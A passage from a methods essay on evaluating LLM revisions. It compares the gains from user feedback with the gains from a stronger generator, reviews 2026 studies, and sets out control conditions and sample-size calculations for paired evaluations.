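An average of 54% of the six models' answers received the worst rating after training on GPT-4o's answers, compared with 14% after training on self-written pairs. In a separate comparison using general-purpose requests, the two methods led to almost identical scores on ordinary benchmarks, so those benchmarks would not have revealed a problem.

Two observations suggest that the models learned to recognise GPT-4o's answers. The training loss on pairs containing those answers fell almost to zero within the first few steps, while the loss on self-written pairs fell slowly. A simple linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's answers from the models' own almost perfectly, but the self-written pairs were much harder to separate.

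But the comparison also changed how the preferred answer was chosen. A reward model selected the self-written answers, whereas GPT-4o's answers were automatically treated as better. When Wang and colleagues also trained on pairs that a reward model had selected from the answers of 11 models, including GPT-4o, 22% of answers received the worst rating. Most of the 40-point gap therefore disappeared, even though other models still wrote many of the answers. The selection may have removed bad preferences or made authorship a less reliable clue, and this experiment can't distinguish the two.

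Attempts to remove the clues didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues used pairs whose preferred answers came from an existing dataset and whose rejected answers came from the model being trained. They matched the answers' average lengths, cleaned up their formatting or kept only pairs that were equally relevant to the request. The share of answers with the worst rating was 51% before these changes and between 49% and 60% after. If the models were relying on authorship, they were detecting it from something subtler than these features.

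### Learning from a copy that has read the feedback

A model can learn from its own revised answers instead of a stronger teacher's. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a model answers, receives feedback and answers again. Training then makes the second answer more likely as a first attempt. This resembles Liu and colleagues' training on revisions, except that the same model writes both answers.

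Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't need a second answer. They run the same model twice on the first answer, once with only the request x and once with the user's next message f as well. For each word or piece of a word yᵢ in the answer, they calculate

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, f, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user then objects that they only wanted yes or no. If the probability of a comma after "YES" is 0.6 without the complaint and 0.1 with it, Aᵢ is log(0.1 / 0.6), or about −1.8. The negative value makes the comma less likely in future. Over a whole answer, training minimises

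Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

where KL measures how far the model's predictions without the message are from its predictions with it. Only the predictions without the message change, so the model learns to behave as if it had already read the complaint.

This removes the effect of a stronger generator by construction. Let p be the model in training and q the model that reads the feedback. The signal that p would receive for an answer y then has two parts:

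log [q(y|x,f) / p(y|x)] = log [q(y|x,f) / q(y|x)] + log [q(y|x) / p(y|x)]

The first part is the change due to feedback, and the second is the difference between the two models. The second part is zero when the models are the same, though it may not be exactly zero in practice because some methods use an average of the model's earlier versions as q. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore builds its training signal from the first part, by comparing q's predictions with and without feedback.

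Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. They also trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of random WildChat conversations:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
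| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding requests (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding requests. Kleine Buening and colleagues also chose the learning rate using this model, which may have helped it. The two Olmo models mostly improved by less than two points.

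GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these conversations, so the gains could have come from imitating a stronger model. To check, Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B directly on those answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its other scores fell too, so imitation can't explain the gains.

The experiment still needs a placebo control. The prompt tells the model to use a future message to guide its answer, and this wording might change its predictions whatever the message says. Random conversations contain much less feedback than filtered ones, yet training on them produced 1.4 points of the 2.6-point gain on AlpacaEval. Training on messages shuffled between conversations would show how much of the gain depends on what users wrote. Kleine Buening and colleagues looked at a few unrelated messages and found values of Aᵢ close to zero, but small changes could add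 up over 50,000 exchanges.

The wording of the prompt also matters because the method only works if the model treats the complaint as an instruction. A complaint that an answer is too long is more likely after a long answer than after a short one, so a model that treated the complaint as a clue to what the answer had been would make long answers *more* likely.

A test with simulated users gives better evidence that the content of the feedback matters. Qwen3-8B played a user who wanted short, casual answers and commented on answers by Qwen3-4B. After 200 exchanges, Qwen3-8B judged Qwen3-4B's answers better than the untrained model's more than 95% of the time. When the simulated user began to ask for the opposite style, the trained model shifted toward it. A general benefit from extra training couldn't produce both changes. But the feedback was about style, and Qwen3-8B both wrote it and judged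 the answers, so the test doesn't show that user feedback makes answers more accurate.

The feedback in these experiments can also come from a stronger model. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compares feedback from GPT-5 mini with feedback that the model in training writes itself. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, used a separate feedback writer that didn't change during training. Its step-by-step comments led to accuracy 5.27 points higher than showing the model a reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than training with only a right-or-wrong signal. The comparison with the reference solution is more informative because both conditions supply outside help with the problem.

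### Comments from a weaker model

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model using feedback from a weaker one. The stronger model answers a question, the weaker one comments, and the stronger one revises its answer. A filter keeps a comment only if the revision is correct and the comment is relevant and useful. Training then moves the stronger model's predictions without the comment towards its predictions with the comment, using the same kind of objective as Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. After each round, the stronger model writes new answers and the weaker one comments on them.

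They first tested the comments without training. The stronger model either answered up to 16 times or went through up to 16 rounds of answering and revising, and a question counted as solved if any final answer was correct:

| Questions | 16 answers | 8 revised answers | 16 revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA) | 83.8% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 77.8% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
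| Competition maths (AIME) | 86.7% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

Jin and colleagues compare the first and last columns. But the stronger model writes two answers to produce each revised one, so it is fairer to compare the first column with the middle one. In that comparison, the advantage shrinks to 2.5 points on the science questions and disappears in maths, though it remains large on instructions. The science questions are also multiple choice, so a comment that merely makes the model switch its answer can raise the share of questions solved at least once.

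Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a comment, but one result suggests that revising alone would have helped on instruction-following. Where they could find one, they reused a comment that had made a correct answer wrong. With 16 revisions, the model still reached 88.0% on IFEval, a gain nearly four-fifths as large as the gain from ordinary comments. On the science questions, the bad comments brought no gain.

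Training also worked better for following instructions than for answering science questions. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, learned from the comments of a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still 68.7% when training ended. On science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter feedback writer improved from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, but fell back to 39.3% by the tenth. Jin and colleagues report the best round, which they chose using the same 121 questions they tested on. Had they chosen it using separate questions, the gain would probably have been smaller.

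A stronger teacher can't explain these improvements, but access to the correct answers might. The filter checks every revision for correctness, so training uses information about which comments led to correct answers. A model could use correctness information without any comments, for example by training on its own correct answers. Jin and colleagues didn't include this comparison. They also didn't train with a generic comment such as "check your answer again", which would have shown whether the weaker model's advice mattered or any request to revise would have worked as well.

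## Designing an evaluation that separates the two gains

Several of the experiments discussed so far lacked one condition that would have settled the question they raised. Madaan and colleagues never had ChatGPT revise Vicuna's drafts without feedback, and Liu and colleagues never had the old chatbots answer the same requests again. Adding a condition usually requires only another batch of model calls, so it makes sense to decide in advance which ones will be needed to support the conclusion.

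### Eight conditions

| Condition | What the generator receives | Contrast it serves | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak draft | Request | Starting point for all revisions | Whether any new answer is better than the old one |
| Weak resample | Request, for a second time | Resample minus draft: bad luck in the draft | How far selecting bad drafts inflates every gain over them |
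| Weak revision, no feedback | Request and draft | Baseline for the weak model's feedback effect | Whether the weak model needed the comment or only a second look |
| Weak revision, feedback | Request, draft and comment | Minus the row above: the weak model's feedback effect | Whether feedback helps the two models equally |
| Strong from scratch | Request | Minus weak resample: the generator effect without feedback | Whether the strong model needed the draft at all |
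| Strong revision, no feedback | Request and draft | Minus strong from scratch: the effect of the draft | Whether the strong model's gain comes from the comment or the draft |
| Strong revision, feedback | Request, draft and comment | Minus the row above: the strong model's feedback effect | Whether the strong model gains anything from comments |
| Strong revision, placebo | Request, draft and an uninformative comment | Real feedback minus placebo: the effect of the comment's content | Whether any comment would have worked as well |

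Estimating the interaction requires all four revisions with and without real feedback. If feedback comes in several rounds, the experiment also needs a retry control with the same number of attempts. For programming tasks, an empty draft is also useful, since Ning and colleagues found that asking a model to review a program could raise accuracy more than anything in the draft did.

### The smallest adequate sets

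Few projects need all eight. Two are enough to find out whether feedback helps a particular generator, namely revisions of the same drafts with and without the comments. If the revisions made with comments are better, then supplying the comments improved them. This comparison doesn't show whether the generator would have done better starting from scratch. It also has no placebo, so it doesn't show whether the comments' content mattered.

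Whether the stronger model is worth using depends on what it would replace. For a service that receives no feedback, the relevant comparison is between fresh answers from the two models. Using the weaker model's original drafts instead would favour the stronger model if those drafts were selected because users had complained about them. For a service that already collects comments, the relevant comparison is between the two models' revisions with feedback. In the planted-error experiment, using this comparison cut the large model's advantage by more than half. Neither comparison shows how much feedback contributes, but a company choosing a model may not need to know that.

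To decide whether training data should include feedback, a developer needs three training sets built from the same requests. The same teacher answers from scratch in the first, revises old drafts without feedback in the second, and revises them with feedback in the third. All three sets include the benefit of imitating a stronger model, so it largely cancels out when they are compared. Without the from-scratch set, a developer could adopt feedback revisions when answers written from scratch would have trained a better model, as they did on WildBench in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Without the no-feedback revisions, any harm from the old drafts would look like harm from the feedback. The untrained model's scores are needed only to find out whether training helped at all.

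### What to hold fixed

Every revision condition should use the same requests and the same drafts, word for word. The instructions should also match, except for the added comment. If one prompt asks for a careful correction and the other only for a better answer, the measured effect of feedback will include the effect of that difference in wording.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends scoring every answer the same way. Generation settings should stay fixed when the question is about a particular prompt, but a test of what each model can do may need different prompts for different models. To measure the effect of feedback, researchers should therefore keep the wording fixed within each generator. To measure the effect of the generator, they can use one wording for both models, which compares them on that prompt, or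 tune the wording for each, which compares what each can do.

Tuning should use requests that are not in the final comparison. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. Each condition should also get the same amount of tuning. If researchers try ten prompts for revising with feedback and only one for revising without it, some of the apparent feedback effect will come from the extra tuning.

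Sampling settings, reasoning effort, model version and provider should match too. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting it to zero to get the same answer each time, unless the model will run that way in practice, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between questions. A temperature of zero doesn't remove all randomness either, since computers that handle many requests at once can still produce slightly different answers.

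The conditions should have the same limit on output tokens, including any hidden reasoning. They may still use different numbers of tokens under that limit, so the evaluation should report the actual counts. If a model writes the feedback, its tokens cost money too, and a developer on a fixed budget should compare feedback with other ways to spend that money.

A limit on response length, such as 300 words, is fair if it applies to every condition. But adjusting the results afterwards for differences in length can remove part of the effect of feedback, because a user who asked for more detail should get a longer answer. It is better to report the lengths and check whether the judge favours longer answers when they are no better.

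The same judge should score all conditions, with the same instructions and information. If the judge receives the user's comment when scoring refined responses, it should also receive the comment when scoring from-scratch answers.

Finally, it helps to run one condition twice and compare the two batches. The true difference is zero, so a large measured difference would point to a fault in the experiment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test like this on two samples from the same model. Such a test might have revealed the mismatch between Gemma4-31B's first attempts in the experiment by Cupiał and colleagues.

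### Scoring the fault and the damage

A revision can fix the original fault and introduce a new one, for example by labeling the chart's axis but putting the months in the wrong order. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked their judge to look for such regressions, but it recorded only a single yes-or-no verdict on whether the revision had addressed the feedback. Separate verdicts on the original fault and on everything else would be more informative.

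To judge the rest of the answer, researchers can write a short list of requirements for each request before generating any revisions. For the sales chart, the code should run, the totals should be correct and the months should be in order. The list should describe a good answer and not the draft, so that it also works for answers written from scratch. Each answer then falls into one of four groups:

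| | Other requirements met | Something else wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fault fixed | Usable answer | Fixed, but with another problem |
| Fault remains | Only the original problem | At least two problems |

The share of usable answers, those that fix the original problem and have no other, shows whether the repair was worth having. Suppose feedback raises the resolution rate from 86% to 95%, but the share of all answers that are fixed but have another problem also rises, from 4% to 12%. Usable answers then rise only from 82% to 83%. Including some good drafts with mistaken complaints would also show how often a generator spoils a correct answer in response to a complaint.

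People should check a sample of verdicts from every condition, because a judge's mistakes affect the size of the measured effect. Let s be the share of fixed faults that the judge recognises and t the share of unfixed faults that it rejects. If both are the same in the two conditions,

measured effect = (s + t − 1) × true effect

If s and t are both 90%, a true effect of 9 points would appear as 7.2. This formula no longer holds if the judge is more lenient towards revisions that echo the comment, because t is then lower with feedback than without it. An agreement rate averaged over all conditions therefore isn't enough.

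### How many requests

Suppose the generator revises each draft once with feedback and once without, and the judge marks each revision as fixed or not fixed. Requests where both revisions succeed or both fail don't help to show which condition is better. The *McNemar test* uses only the disagreements. If feedback alone fixed the fault on b requests and its absence did so on c, the test statistic is

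(b − c)² / (b + c)

which is large when the disagreements split too unevenly to be coin tosses. The number of requests an experiment needs is about

n = ( 1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²) )² / d²

where p is the share of requests on which the two conditions disagree and d is the difference between their success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, meaning that the experiment would detect a true difference of size d four times in five.

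| Fixed only with feedback | Fixed only without | Difference | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9 points | About 105 |
| 6.5% | 4.5% | 2 points | About 2,160 |

The conditions disagree on 11% of requests in both rows, but the difference between them is 4.5 times smaller in the bottom row, so detecting it takes about 20 times as many requests. The top row resembles the large model's results on planted errors. That model fixed the fault only with feedback in 205 of 2,000 drafts, and the overall rates imply that it fixed about 19 only without feedback.

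Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a slightly simpler formula that gives 99 and about 2,150. Across 40 comparisons of real models, the paired calculation typically required less than half as many questions as one that ignored the pairing. Kotawala also found that several common calculators assume separate groups, and that correcting their output for the pairing in the obvious way can wrongly halve the answer. In one example, this gave 515 questions instead of 1,028.

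With 105 requests there would be only about 12 disagreements, so an exact version of the test is safer. Its power is about 79%, and adding ten requests would provide a small margin. Testing more contrasts also increases the number of requests needed. If the 5% risk of a false alarm is split equally among three contrasts, the top row needs about 140 requests.

A pilot can give a rough estimate of the disagreement rate, which affects how small a difference an experiment of a given size can detect. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, which gave 80% power only for differences of at least 8.3 points. A non-significant result from such a comparison is weak evidence against a 5-point effect. Researchers who want to conclude that feedback makes no practical difference should decide beforehand the largest effect they would ignore,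 then check that the whole confidence interval is within that limit.

### Why interactions take more

An interaction is the difference between two feedback effects, so its estimate includes the random error of both. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the rule of thumb in its title. In a balanced experiment, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, which here is the feedback effect averaged over both generators. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, and the sample has to be 4² = 16 times as large to compensate.

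The difference in sample size is less extreme when the interaction is compared with one generator's feedback effect. Suppose feedback adds 9 points for the weak model and 4.5 for the strong one, with 11% disagreement for each. If their disagreements are unrelated, detecting the 4.5-point interaction takes about 810 requests, roughly eight times the 105 needed to detect the weak model's effect. Each request also needs four revisions instead of two. Using the same requests for both models may reduce the number of requests somewhat, because the models may benefit from many of the same comments.

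A common shortcut is to test each model separately and report an interaction if only one result is significant. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this among the reasons so many studies appear to find interactions. With 100 requests, each effect has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 9-point effect would be significant and a 5-point effect would not. But the 4-point difference between them has a standard error of 4.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

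### Several answers to the same request

A single pair of revisions can give the wrong impression of a request. Suppose a generator fixes a fault on 90% of attempts with feedback and 70% without. In 7% of pairs, only the revision without feedback will succeed, even though feedback makes success more likely. The 1% of faults fixed only without feedback in the example above may therefore be due to chance rather than harm from the feedback.

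Generating several revisions per condition and averaging their scores reduces the noise from randomness in the answers. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that this randomness usually caused more error than the choice of questions. Miller gives an example with 198 questions in which increasing the number of answers each model gives per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

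Ten answers to one request still count as one request, so the analysis should average their scores first and then compare the averages across requests. Because an average isn't a yes or a no, a paired *t*-test or a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly redraws the requests at random, replaces the McNemar test. Extra answers also can't make up for an unrepresentative set of requests; if all the requests are about charts, more answers will only make the result about charts more precise.

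### Requests from the same conversation

One user may complain three times in a conversation, and the three requests will probably share a topic, a writing style and a chatbot. Treating them as independent makes the result look too precise. The standard correction multiplies the required sample by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the average number of requests per conversation and r is how strongly the feedback effect on one request correlates with the effect on another from the same conversation. The same correction applies to the four faulty versions that Don-Yehiya and colleagues made of each answer. If r were 0.2, the multiplier would be 1.6, and their 2,000 drafts would carry as much information as 1,250 unrelated ones.

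Even a small correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. Kotawala grouped a test of 12,032 questions into 14 subjects. For one pair of models the correlation was only 0.036, but the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621 because one model's advantage came mainly from certain subjects. Miller found that correcting for grouping made the standard error about three times as large on a reading test where many questions share a passage.

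With a bootstrap, the solution is to redraw whole conversations instead of single requests. If some users contributed many conversations, it should redraw users.

### Results for other requests, wordings and models

A result can apply to the requests in the test or to other requests like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of requests could have given a different result. Most claims about feedback apply to requests beyond those in the test.

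The same distinction applies to generators and to the wording of instructions. Suppose the true feedback effect varies between generators with a standard deviation of 10 points. As an estimate for models in general, an average over two generators has a standard error of at least 10 / √2, or about 7 points, however many requests are used. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in rankings of models that worked through different *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the tests covered too few scaffolds.

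If every generator works on every request under every wording, the factors are *crossed*, and a mixed-effects model can estimate them together. A simple version is

log-odds of a fix = β₀ + β₁F + β₂G + β₃FG + request + (request × F) + wording + (wording × F)

where F is 1 with feedback and 0 without, and G is 1 for the strong model and 0 for the weak one. The request and wording terms vary at random. The two terms multiplied by F allow feedback to help more on some requests, or under some wordings, than on others. Leaving them out would usually make β₁ look too certain. β₃ measures the interaction on the odds scale, so anyone who wants it in points has to convert the predictions back to resolution rates.

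This method can't make up for having very few models. A simulated example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) used only three or four models and wordings, and the interval for the variation between models ran from 0.020 to 4.136. With two generators, it is better to name them and draw conclusions only about those two.

Judges are another source of variation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in an average safety score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. A comparison between two conditions is less affected by the choice of judge, because a strict judge lowers both scores. But a judge that favors the polish of unguided revisions changes the difference between the conditions, so at least one other judge should score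 the same answers.

### Separate training runs

Comparing trained models requires more than one run per training set. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and an unlucky run can affect every test question at once. Wang points out that variation between training seeds therefore doesn't average out over questions, unlike the randomness in separate answers.

Suppose the scores of identical training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per training set, the difference between two sets has a standard error of 2.8 points, before counting any uncertainty from the test questions. Five runs per set would reduce it to about 1.3. Adding test questions would not reduce this part of the error, and a small test would remain a separate source of error however many runs were added.

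Repeating the training on the same revisions also doesn't measure the randomness in how the teacher wrote them. A stronger design would have the teacher write a new set of answers for each run. All the sets should contain the same number of examples, and any hyperparameter tuning should be equal across sets and use questions outside the final test.

### A specimen result

Before collecting the data, researchers should write down their main contrast, outcome and sample size. Afterwards they should publish the prompts, settings, model versions and individual verdicts, as well as the averages. A result from a modest experiment might then read as follows, with invented numbers:

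Model B revised 400 of Model A's answers, each given to a different user, after the user had pointed out a fault. It fixed the fault in 88% of cases with the user's comment and 80% without it, a difference of 8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 11.6). Other problems appeared in 6% of revisions with the comment and 5% without it, a difference of 1 point (−1.4 to 3.4). When Model B answered the same requests from scratch, 87% of its answers were free of the fault, 1 point fewer than its revisions with the comment (−2.7 to 4.7). User comments therefore helped Model B revise these answers, but the experiment does not show that revising with comments is better than starting again. The experiment had no placebo comments, so part of the 8 points could come from receiving any comment at all. Model B was the only generator tested, and the results do not show whether comments would help a weaker model more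 or improve a model trained on the revisions.
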